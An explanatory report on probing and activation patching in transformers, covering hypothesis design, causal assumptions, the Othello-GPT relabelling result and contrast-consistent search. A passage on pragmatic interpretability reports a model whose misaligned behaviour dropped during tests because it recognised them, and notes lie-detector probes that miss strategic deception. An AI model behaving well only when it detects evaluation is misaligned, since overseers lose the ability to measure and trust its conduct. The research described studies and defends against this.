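# Well-posed hypotheses for probing and activation patching experiments

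## What do probing and activation patching do?

Probing and activation patching are methods for studying what a neural network computes between its input and its output. Both work on activations, the numbers the network produces internally for a given input. In probing, a researcher trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input, such as the tense of a sentence or whether a statement is true, from the activations alone. In activation patching, the researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with ones saved from a run on another input, and observes the effect on the output. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how trained networks produce their behavior, now use both methods mainly on transformers, the type of network behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

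### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are the pieces the model cuts text into, often whole words and sometimes fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for example, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026).

The model turns each token into a vector, a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors up through a stack of layers. No layer replaces a vector outright. Each one adds to it, so the vector at a given token position is a running total, which researchers call the residual stream:

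stream after a layer = stream before it + output of its attention heads + output of its MLP layer

Attention heads move information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over only that position and the earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, and the head uses them to write a weighted mixture of the information at those positions into the stream. A head "attends" to the positions with large weights. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer applies the same nonlinear transformation to each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives a rough division of labour in which attention routes information and the MLP layers do much of the feature transformation and fact retrieval.

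After the last layer, the model converts the final vector at each position into one raw score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. To get probabilities, it exponentiates every logit and divides each result by the sum of the results. Adding the same constant to all the logits therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little by itself. But the difference between two logits determines how many times more probable one token is than the other. For example, a difference of 2 corresponds to a factor of e², about 7.4. Researchers measure how strongly the model favours one answer over a rival by the logit difference, which is the first answer's logit minus the rival's.

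In this report, a site is any place in a model's computation where a researcher can read or replace an activation, such as the residual stream at one layer and position, the output of one attention head, or a single direction within one of these vectors.

### Probing

Suppose the question is whether the residual stream at layer 6 carries the tense of a sentence. The researcher collects sentences and labels each one, 1 for past and 0 for present. Then the model runs on every sentence, with its own weights fixed, and the researcher saves the layer-6 activation at the last token. The result is a table with one row per sentence: a vector and a label. The researcher sets some rows aside and fits a linear classifier to the rest, usually by logistic regression, which computes

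p = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, p is the probability that the label is 1, and fitting means choosing the weights w and the constant b. Suppose a toy activation has two numbers, h = (2, −1), and the fitted values are w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1. Then w·h + b = 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5 and p is about 0.82, so the probe classifies the activation as "past".

Finally, the researcher tests the classifier on the rows set aside earlier, because an activation has so many entries that a classifier can often fit its training rows by chance. The score on this held-out data is the decodability of the property at that site. The score depends on more than the site. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, writes it as a function of the probe, the probing data, the model under study and that model's training data.

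Probes are commonly scored by accuracy or by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that the probe labels correctly at a chosen cut-off, typically p = 0.5. AUROC doesn't require choosing a cut-off. The curve plots the share of positive examples that the probe labels positive against the share of negative examples that it wrongly labels positive, as the cut-off varies. The area under the curve equals the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one (*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, 2026).

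Accuracy and AUROC can differ on the same set of scores. Suppose a probe gives three past-tense sentences scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two present-tense sentences 0.6 and 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.5, it classifies three of the five correctly, an accuracy of 60%. AUROC compares every past-tense sentence with every present-tense one. The past-tense sentence scores higher in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 means chance. An AUROC of 0 means every pair is ranked the wrong way round, so reversing the probe's answers would make it perfect. AUROC also doesn't depend on how common each label is. If nine in ten sentences are in the past tense, a probe that gives every sentence the same high score has an accuracy of 90% but an AUROC of only 0.5.

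Researchers repeat this procedure at many sites. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a typical example, probes for errors by fitting a separate logistic regression at every layer. It divides the data into five parts, uses each part once as the held-out set, and selects the layer with the highest average AUROC. The paper keeps the probe linear for the usual reason, which is that a linear probe succeeds only if a flat boundary separates the two classes, whereas a more flexible classifier could reach high accuracy by drawing complicated boundaries that correspond to no interpretable direction in the activations.

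A linear probe partly measures the format of the information in a layer. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, start from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that no layer can contain more information about the input than the layer it was computed from. Yet when they attached linear probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error in naming the object in the picture fell from 0.99 on the raw pixels to 0.31 at the deepest of the sixteen points they measured inside the network, and it fell at almost every step. The layers had rearranged the existing information about the object into a form that a linear classifier could use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion beside the same file printed as hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information,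 but a person can recognize the lion quickly only from the photograph.

That paper introduced the name "probes" and compared them to thermometers that measure the network at many points without influencing it. Belinkov traces the idea slightly further back, to two 2015 studies by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Probes have since also been used as safety monitors that flag deception or high-stakes requests while a model is running. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes that shift.

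### Activation patching

Patching starts from two prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour under study, and the corrupted prompt is a close variant that does not. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, use "The Eiffel Tower is in", which calls for "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which calls for "Rome". The two should have the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other. The experiment then takes three runs of the model, or forward passes:

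1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen site replace the activation with the one saved in the clean run. Let the model compute everything after that as usual.

If the third run yields "Paris" although the text still mentions only the Colosseum, the replaced activation caused the change, since nothing else was different. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, who built a browser tool for such experiments, copying the layer-20 state at the token "Tower" into a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of" switches the model's prediction from Rome to Paris. Researchers normally repeat the third run for every layer and position, or for every attention head, and plot the results as a map of the network.

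The choice of prompts determines what a patching experiment can find. An activation computed on "The Colosseum is in" reflects the language of the sentence, the landmark, and the fact that the sentence is about a location, among other things. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that pairing this prompt with "The Louvre is in" varies the landmark and holds the rest constant, while pairing it with an Italian translation varies the language. They also distinguish denoising, the direction described here, which patches clean activations into the corrupted run, from noising, which patches corrupted activations into the clean run.

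To put a number on the effect, researchers compare logit differences across the three runs. The values below are invented for illustration.

| Run | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Corrupted | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| Patched | 13.5 | 11 | 2.5 |

The normalised patch score is the distance that the patch moved the logit difference, as a fraction of the distance between the corrupted and the clean run:

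patch score = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75

A score of 0 means that the patch left the logit difference at its value in the corrupted run, and a score of 1 means that it fully restored the clean value. Most scores lie between 0 and 1, but they can fall outside that range. For example, a patch that pushed the model further towards "Rome", to a difference of −2.6, would score −0.1. The two cities tie when the patched difference is 0, which corresponds to a score of one third in this example, so the answer doesn't always flip at 0.5.

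Logits are used instead of the probability of "Paris" because the residual stream is a sum and the logits are close to a linear function of it, so each component contributes a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. Probabilities lack this property. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, a component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on its initial probability. Taking the difference also cancels out the effect of any component that raises the logits of "Paris" and "Rome" equally, such as one that favours city names in general.

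Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, borrowed activation patching from the statistics of cause and effect, where a typical question is how much of a drug's effect on patients comes from the aspirin they take for its side effects. In their study, a neuron or an attention head takes the place of the aspirin. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", a model rated "he" 0.14 times as probable as "she"; with "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the prompt, set one component to the value it takes when the word is "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. They called this change the component's indirect effect. In GPT-2 small, on a related set of sentences with pronouns, replacing 10 attention heads had as large an effect as replacing all 144. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The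 Quest for the Right Mediator*, a history of such methods, credit this study with making causal experiments on network components popular. Activation patching is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention.

### Indirect object identification

Researchers learned much of what they know about patching from GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each that is tiny by present standards, and from one task, indirect object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, whose name occurs twice. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit for the indirect object minus the logit for the subject. The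 average over 100,000 examples was 3.56, a difference at which the correct name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The correct name had the higher logit in 99.3% of examples.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower success rate for the same model, 79.7%, presumably because it counts a success only when the right name scores higher than every other token, not just the other name. It also explains that the task remains in use because the answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, the model fails on some prompts, and results can be compared with earlier work.

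The task suits patching because a corrupted prompt is easy to make. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" gives "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", and the right answer becomes "John". Every other word stays the same, and the logit difference between Mary and John changes sign.

A simple procedure solves the task: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues argue that GPT-2 small does roughly this, by means of a circuit. A circuit is a set of model components, with the connections between them, that a researcher proposes as the part of the network that carries out a behaviour. Theirs consists of 26 attention heads in seven classes, three of which correspond to the steps of the procedure:

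- Duplicate Token Heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before.
- S-Inhibition Heads act at the last token. They pick up that signal and steer the next class of heads away from "John".
- Name Mover Heads, also at the last token, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The other four classes include heads that help detect the repetition, heads that lower the score of the right answer, and backup heads that take over when the researcher disables the Name Movers.

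To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with a refinement of patching. They took activations from sentences with three unrelated names and inserted them into runs on IOI sentences, limiting the effect of each insertion to one chosen path through the network. Replacing any of three heads in the later layers, called Name Movers, along the direct path to the output caused a large drop in the logit difference. These heads put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the indirect object. In a separate test of copying, they reproduced the input name more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

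### Reading a property and changing it

A researcher could apply both methods to the same vector in this model, such as the residual stream at the last token of an IOI prompt, halfway up the network. To probe it, the researcher would label each prompt by whether the repeated name is the first or second name in the sentence, then train a classifier to recover that label from the vector. To patch it, the researcher would take the vector from the prompt in which Mary does the giving, insert it into the run in which John does, and measure how far the logit difference moves towards "John".

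The probing experiment relates the vector to a label that the researcher supplied. It does not change the model's computation or use the model's answer, so deleting every layer above the probed site would leave the probe's accuracy the same. The patching experiment relates the vector to the model's answer, so it needs the later layers to turn the altered vector into an output. It does not need labels for the vectors. The researcher specifies the property under study only by choosing the two prompts, and the patch carries over every difference between the two vectors, including any the researcher has no name for.

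## What makes a hypothesis about a model's internals well-posed?

Suppose a probe at layer 14 predicts with 95% accuracy whether a statement is true, and patching one attention head in the same layer gives a score of 0.6. Both numbers may be correct without showing what the model does with the truth of the statement. A hypothesis about the model is well-posed if it specifies a quantity the experiment can measure, the inputs the hypothesis applies to, and a result that would show it is wrong.

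### What the evidence determines

In statistics, an estimand is the quantity that would answer a question if one could compute it exactly, and an estimator is a procedure that approximates it from data. In a probing experiment, the estimand might be the best accuracy any linear classifier could reach on all sentences of a certain kind, and the estimator might be a logistic regression fitted to 2,000 of them. In *Position*, a paper on causality in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to state the estimand because words such as "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" refer to different quantities in different papers.

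Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the estimand of a patching experiment as an average:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

Here X is a pair of clean and corrupted prompts, I is the set of components whose activations the researcher replaces, and Y is the normalised patch score, clipped to the range 0 to 1. D and Π are the distributions of prompts and interventions, and both are part of the claim. In a related kind of experiment, a random mask selects which internal variables to swap between two runs. Swapping each variable with probability 0.1 tests whether an explanation holds under mild changes. Raising the probability to 0.5 makes the same score a test of a much more demanding claim.

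A score from a finite sample differs from θ by chance. Asiaee bounds this error with Hoeffding's inequality. The average of n independent tests lies within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of θ with probability at least 1 − δ. At 95% confidence, this margin is 0.043 for 1,000 tests and 0.014 for 10,000.

Larger samples do not help distinguish between two explanations that predict the same data. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish, which requires choosing a gender. Suppose every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor. A neuron that causes the model to write the masculine "el" could be responding to the profession or to the gender. Both hypotheses fit every sentence, so they belong to the same equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that cannot be distinguished using the available evidence.

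An estimand is identifiable if the evidence, together with the stated assumptions, determines its value, so that all hypotheses in the equivalence class agree on it. The neuron's effect on the choice of "el" in these sentences is identifiable because it is the same under both hypotheses. But the evidence doesn't determine whether the model infers gender from profession, which would be a bias. A sentence about a female doctor would separate the hypotheses, since only a neuron that responds to the profession should be active. Joshi and colleagues compare such cases to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

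### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of modern causal inference theory, sorts questions into three levels. Joshi and colleagues illustrate the levels with refusal, which is when a model declines to answer a harmful request.

| Level | Question | Supported conclusion | Unsupported conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do the activations at this layer predict whether the model refuses? | Refusal is decodable from this layer. | The model represents refusal here, or this layer computes it. |
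| Intervention | Does replacing these activations change how often the model refuses? | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions. | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new jailbreaks. |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, which change would have made it refuse? | In this forward pass, that change would have caused a refusal. | The same change works on other prompts. |

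An activation h is associated with the model's response y if p(y | h) differs from the overall rate p(y). For a refusal, p(y | h) is the probability that the model refuses given the activation. The two probabilities can differ even if nothing later in the network uses h. For example, an earlier layer may detect that a request mentions weapons and affect both h and the refusal by separate routes.

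An intervention experiment estimates p(y | do(h := h̃)), where "do" is Pearl's notation for setting h to a chosen value h̃. Since the researcher sets the value, a common cause of h and y cannot explain the result. But other parts of the network may be able to produce the same effect, so the experiment does not show that the model needs this layer to refuse.

Interventions and counterfactuals are harder to tell apart for a network than for a patient, because a researcher can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot withhold a drug the patient has already taken. Asiaee notes that a fixed input and a fixed intervention always give the same result, so patching seems to answer the counterfactual question directly, at least for that prompt and activation. Joshi and colleagues still class standard patching as interventional, because a counterfactual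 also requires a structural model of what stays fixed, and they list as an open question when the two coincide in transformers. The distinction matters most for claims about concepts. For example, rerunning the network can test the counterfactual "Had the model recognised the request as harmful, it would have refused" only if the researcher already knows which activation corresponds to recognising harm.

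Published claims are often worded more strongly than their evidence supports. In a pilot study of 50 papers and 186 claims, Joshi and colleagues rated each claim's method and wording on the same three levels: association ("is decodable from"), intervention ("causally affects") and counterfactual ("encodes" or "the circuit"). The wording was at a higher level than the method in 53.5% of the claims they could score. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 annotated the claims under human oversight. When seven models repeated the exercise, the figure ranged from 34% to 66%.

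Much of the result depends on the verb "encodes", which the study's codebook treats as counterfactual but its checklist for authors treats as associational. The percentage is therefore a better measure of ambiguous vocabulary than of false findings, and Joshi and colleagues present it that way. A hypothesis avoids this ambiguity if it names the measurement, as in "the property is decodable at this site" or "patching this site changes the output".

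### Falsifiability

A hypothesis is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper made this a condition for any scientific statement about reality, and Leavitt and Morcos (2020) applied it to neural networks in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*. They worried about methods whose results look convincing whether or not they reflect the model. Saliency maps, for instance, are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, but an earlier study found that many hardly changed when researchers reset the classifier's weights to random values. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. It reports that probing and even causal analyses can also produce plausible explanations of untrained networks.

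Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a claim by rewriting one several times. They start with "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of DNN function". A DNN is a deep neural network, and a feature-selective neuron responds mainly to a particular feature, such as curves. No experiment could refute this claim, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. The hypothesis that such neurons exist is falsifiable but weak, since they could exist without mattering. A stronger hypothesis is that ablating them (switching them off) lowers the network's accuracy.

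The strongest version of the hypothesis also predicts that ablating curve-selective neurons should reduce accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the neurons are. It includes a competing hypothesis, that the network relies on features spread across many neurons. If so, removing a direction that combines several neurons should do more harm than removing single neurons.

Lee and colleagues also ask that findings be reproducible and predict behaviour on new kinds of input. In their translation example, the neuron's response could replicate perfectly on similar data without showing whether it tracks profession or gender. Only sentences that break the usual link between the two can settle that. They rate probing as reproducible, but only "maybe" falsifiable or predictive. They also report that claims based on interventions fail in practice when changing a feature affects several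 behaviours at once, works on one input but not on a similar one, or turns out to be one of several changes with the same effect.

### The parts of a hypothesis

"This head makes the model truthful" is about as vague as the claim Leavitt and Morcos started from. The table turns it into a testable hypothesis about head 5 of layer 14 in an invented model.

| Part | What the vague claim leaves open | Testable version |
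|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and prompts | Truthful about what, and in which situations? | The model correctly answers "Yes" or "No" to "Is this statement true?" after English sentences such as "Lyon is in France", covering 500 large cities. |
| Target variable | Is it the truth of a statement, the model's honesty or its confidence? | Whether the statement is true, with the values true and false, labelled from an atlas. |
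| Site | Does the claim cover every token position? | The output of head 5 in layer 14 at the last token. |
| Relation | What does "makes" mean? | Used: later layers rely on this output to choose the answer. |
| Metric | How large is the effect? | The average normalised patch score, based on the logit difference between "Yes" and "No". |
| Rival hypotheses | What else could explain the effect? | The head carries the answer word, or how often the city and country occur together in text. |
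| Refuting result | Could the claim fail? | A score below 0.3, either on the original question or on a reversed one. |

A researcher can label a property precisely and still have chosen the wrong target variable. The claimed relation between the model component and the variable determines which experiment is relevant. A probe can show that a statement's truth is decodable from an attention head's output, but showing that the model uses this information requires an intervention. To claim that the head computes truth, the researcher would also have to show that the information was not already available in that form in the activations the head reads.

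Asking "Is this statement false?" separates the target variable, the truth of the statement, from the answer word. When the model has read a true statement and the question "Is this statement true?", it is about to answer "Yes", so the head's output could carry either the truth of the statement or only the word "Yes". If the researcher patches that output into a run that asks the same question about a false statement, both hypotheses predict a shift from "No" to "Yes". So the researcher also patches it into a run that asks "Is this statement false?" about a false statement, where the right answer is already "Yes". The answer should move towards "No" if the output carries truth, and stay at "Yes" if it carries only the word.

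Negated sentences test the other rival hypothesis, that the head tracks how often two names occur together. "Lyon is not in France" is false, even though the two names often do. The head's output on this sentence should therefore act like its output on other false statements only if the head carries information about whether a statement is true.

Another rival explanation for any patching result is that inserting an activation from another run may disturb the output regardless of what the activation represents. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) reports a related problem in tests of whether models' explanations of their answers draw on a misleading hint in the prompt. In the strongest case, a direction in the activations predicted the hint almost perfectly, and editing the activations along it had a clear effect. But editing along a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled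 labels reproduced 61 to 76% of that effect. For the truthful head, a comparable check is to patch in its output from a different statement with the same truth value, which should leave the answer roughly unchanged.

The cut-off of 0.3 is arbitrary, but setting it in advance is meant to stop the researcher from quietly retreating to a weaker claim after seeing the data. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) also describes this benefit. A score of 0.1 would refute the hypothesis in the table, but it would not show that the model makes no use of information about whether statements are true, because it might use that information at another site or in another format. Eftekharizadeh therefore treats a failed test of causal use as "not established" rather than as evidence of absence.

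### Assumptions behind causal claims

Even a hypothesis with all these parts relies on assumptions that connect the measured effect to a mechanism. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a paper that calls for disclosing such assumptions, list three for activation patching:

- Circuit completeness: the components under study account for all the causal pathways.
- Pathway exclusivity: the patch does not activate parallel circuits that are normally dormant, a concern that arises especially when researchers patch only a subspace of an activation.
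- Metric sufficiency: the metric reflects the causal property in question.

Their list for probing is different:

- Causal locality: the relevant representation sits in individual neurons or small subspaces.
- Intervention completeness: ablation removes everything the network represents about the concept.
- Behavioural sufficiency: changes in behaviour after the ablation reflect the concept itself.

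Not every claim needs every assumption. The hypothesis about the truthful head does not depend on circuit completeness, because it allows for other routes to the answer. The assumptions for probing apply only to experiments that ablate what the probe found, so a claim that information is decodable, and nothing more, needs none of them.

Lin and Liu also audited how often papers disclose their assumptions. One coder examined ten prominent papers, chosen to cover several kinds of research, including circuit discovery and probing. The coder recorded whether the abstract makes a causal claim and gives a basis for it, whether the main text states the assumptions, whether the paper includes a test that could falsify the claim, and whether it presents a validation metric, such as a patching effect, as causal support without separating it from the assumptions. A causal claim counted as explicit if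 it used wording such as "causal effect of X on Y". Merely calling patching a "causal intervention" counted as implicit.

None of the ten papers had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Eight abstracts implied a causal claim, and the other two stated one without giving its basis. No paper contained a full falsifiability test, and three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five papers presented a validation metric as evidence for a causal claim, and three more did so with caveats.

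Two people independently coded a sample of 30 papers, using each paper's abstract and basic details such as title and venue. Neither recorded a dedicated section on assumptions for any paper. Either 19 or 26 papers substituted a validation metric for assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.56 for the type of causal claim, 0.52 for falsifiability, 0.43 for validation metrics and 0.26 for the disclosure of assumptions.

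The larger sample adds less evidence than its size suggests because it was coded from abstracts, which do not contain sections. The coders would probably have found no assumptions section even if all 30 papers had listed their assumptions in the main text. Lin and Liu interpret the coders' low agreement on disclosure as a sign that papers state their assumptions unclearly, but an unclear coding rule would have the same effect. They also acknowledge that papers chosen on purpose cannot show how common a practice is across the field. The best evidence is the smaller audit, which drew on the main texts and included Wang and colleagues' study of indirect object identification.

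The case for disclosure does not depend on these counts. Lin and Liu take their model from econometrics, where authors who claim a causal effect state the assumptions that support it, which gives critics something specific to dispute. They propose five requirements:

1. Say in the abstract whether the claim is causal or associational.
2. If it is causal, name the strategy that identifies the effect.
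3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a finding that would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

A paper on the indirect object circuit, for example, would state that the circuit's heads account for every pathway and then test that claim. Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become boilerplate. They exempt papers that make no causal claims.

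### When performance is enough

Some uses of a model's internals need no claim about mechanism. Suppose a company attaches a probe to a deployed model to flag dangerous requests. The estimands are the share of dangerous requests that the probe catches and the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake, on the traffic it will receive. These rates don't depend on whether the model itself uses the direction that the probe reads. Joshi and colleagues single out the paper on production probes for Gemini as an example of well-calibrated wording, because it makes claims about the system's performance but none about mechanism.

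Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in late 2025, makes a broader case for this approach. The company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and now judges methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for a safety goal. The paper's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0% because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They had obtained the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, with a very incomplete understanding of the model.

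Interpreting the 8% as the model's behaviour when it does not suspect a test is still a causal claim. Subtracting the direction might have caused the misbehaviour in some other way, and the DeepMind team calls ruling out such side effects a core difficulty. The team also warns that a lie detector could pass a benchmark by catching explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", and still miss strategic deception. For projects that aim at understanding, it recommends using falsifiable predictions as proxy tasks.

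Critics of the pragmatic approach ask when a success will carry over to new data. Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that researchers who understand why a method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working. Joshi and colleagues argue in terms of identifiability that success on a proxy task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out internal explanations consistent with success on the proxy but failure on the real goal.

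Both sides can cite the same kind of evidence. The DeepMind team expected probes built on sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many rarely active features, to generalise better to unfamiliar data, but they largely did not. The team thinks this shows the value of proxy tasks, because better scores on internal metrics had not revealed the problem. Joshi and colleagues attribute similar failures to training data that did not determine which features would generalise. They have not yet shown that their framework can predict such failures, and leave this to future work.

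If labelled examples of the new conditions exist, testing the detector on them is simpler than working out its mechanism. The argument for understanding the mechanism is strongest when nobody can collect such examples, as with deception by models more capable than any researchers can study today.

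## How is the target variable chosen, and what happens when it is the wrong one?

A researcher has to choose the target variable, the property that a hypothesis is about, before fitting a probe or picking a pair of prompts. The choice usually comes from a human description of the task, but the network may compute something else. In one case, relabelling the squares of a game board reversed a published conclusion about how a network stores the position. In another, a method meant to find what a model knows without using labels often found whichever property stood out most in the data.

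### Black and white, or mine and yours

Othello is a board game in which two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 grid. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and all the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million random games. Its input for each game was only a list of squares, with no board, colours or rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because another copy, trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, had an error rate of only 0.02% on games outside its training data.

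Li and colleagues then asked whether the network tracks the board internally. They fitted probes at every layer to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. The error rate of the linear probes never fell below 20.4%, not much better than the 26.7% that such probes reached on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer, which can learn non-linear functions, got the error down to 1.7%. They concluded that the network represents the board, but in an essentially non-linear format.

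In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) studied the same network but changed the labels. They labelled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The table shows the lowest error rate each kind of probe reached at any layer.

| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
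|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| Non-linear: black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

The relabelling matters because the players alternate. A black disc that stays on its square is "mine" when black is about to move, "yours" one move later, and "mine" again after that. Let c be the colour of a disc (+1 for black, −1 for white), t the player to move (+1 for black, −1 for white) and m the owner (+1 for mine, −1 for yours). Then

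c = t × m

Suppose the network stores t and m along separate directions. A linear probe for colour can only compute a weighted sum of them plus a constant, a·t + b·m + k, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. A disc is black if t and m are both +1 or both −1. The probe's outputs for these two cases add up to 2k, so k has to be positive. The two outputs for white discs, where t and m have opposite signs, also add up to 2k, so k has to be negative. No linear probe can satisfy both conditions, but a non-linear one can recover colour by, in effect, multiplying t by m.

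The error rates fit this explanation. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the others would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the probes with a floor, the accuracy possible without working out which discs have changed colour. The linear probe for black and white scored below this floor, while the one for mine and theirs recovered 92% of the headroom above it.

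*Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 book, raises another worry about the original result, that the non-linear probe may itself have computed the board. But the same kind of probe had an error rate of at least 25.4% on an untrained network, so the trained network must have done most of the computation. The probe may have done only the last step, converting owner to colour.

Both teams also edited the activations to see whether the predicted moves would change to match. Li and colleagues used gradient descent to adjust them until their probe classified one square as a different colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting every missing or illegal move as an error. The edit reduced the average from 2.68 errors per position to 0.12, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues reduced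 the average from 2.72 to 0.10 by simply adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the residual stream.

The successful intervention in the first study could not have revealed the problem with its labels, because in any single position, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing its owner. The match between colour and owner changes only when the turn changes. Nanda and colleagues therefore overturned the claim about the format of the board representation, but not the finding that the network uses one. The claim about format also depended on the choice of positions. If the data had included only positions with black to move, "black" would always have meant "mine", and a linear probe for colour would have worked.

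Later studies have extended the result to other networks. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reviews work that found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and report up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout without supervision. The labels may still be too coarse. With a separate probe for each square, "D3 is mine" and "E3 is mine" are unrelated facts, whereas *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) treats squares and colours as distinct concepts with a shared structure.

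Nanda and colleagues warn researchers against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They imagine a model of the physical world with a neuron that stores the square of the distance between two objects. A researcher who probes for distance will call this representation non-linear, while one who starts from Newton's law of gravity, which uses the squared distance, will call it linear.

### Looking for knowledge without labels

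Labelling the discs on a board is easy once the researcher has chosen a vocabulary. It is harder to label what a language model knows, since people may be wrong about the answers or unable to check them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to replace labels with a rule of logic: the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

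1. Write each yes-no question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Save the activation at the last token of each version. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply read the last word.
3. Fit a linear probe that assigns each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", by minimising the average loss over all questions.
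4. Answer "Yes" to a question if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

The loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term penalises inconsistency. The second stops the probe from minimising the loss by assigning 0.5 to everything, which would be perfectly consistent but useless. That solution has a loss of 0.25, whereas probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 have a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and probabilities of 1 and 0 have a loss of zero. The loss does not determine which side of the probe means "Yes", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better one.

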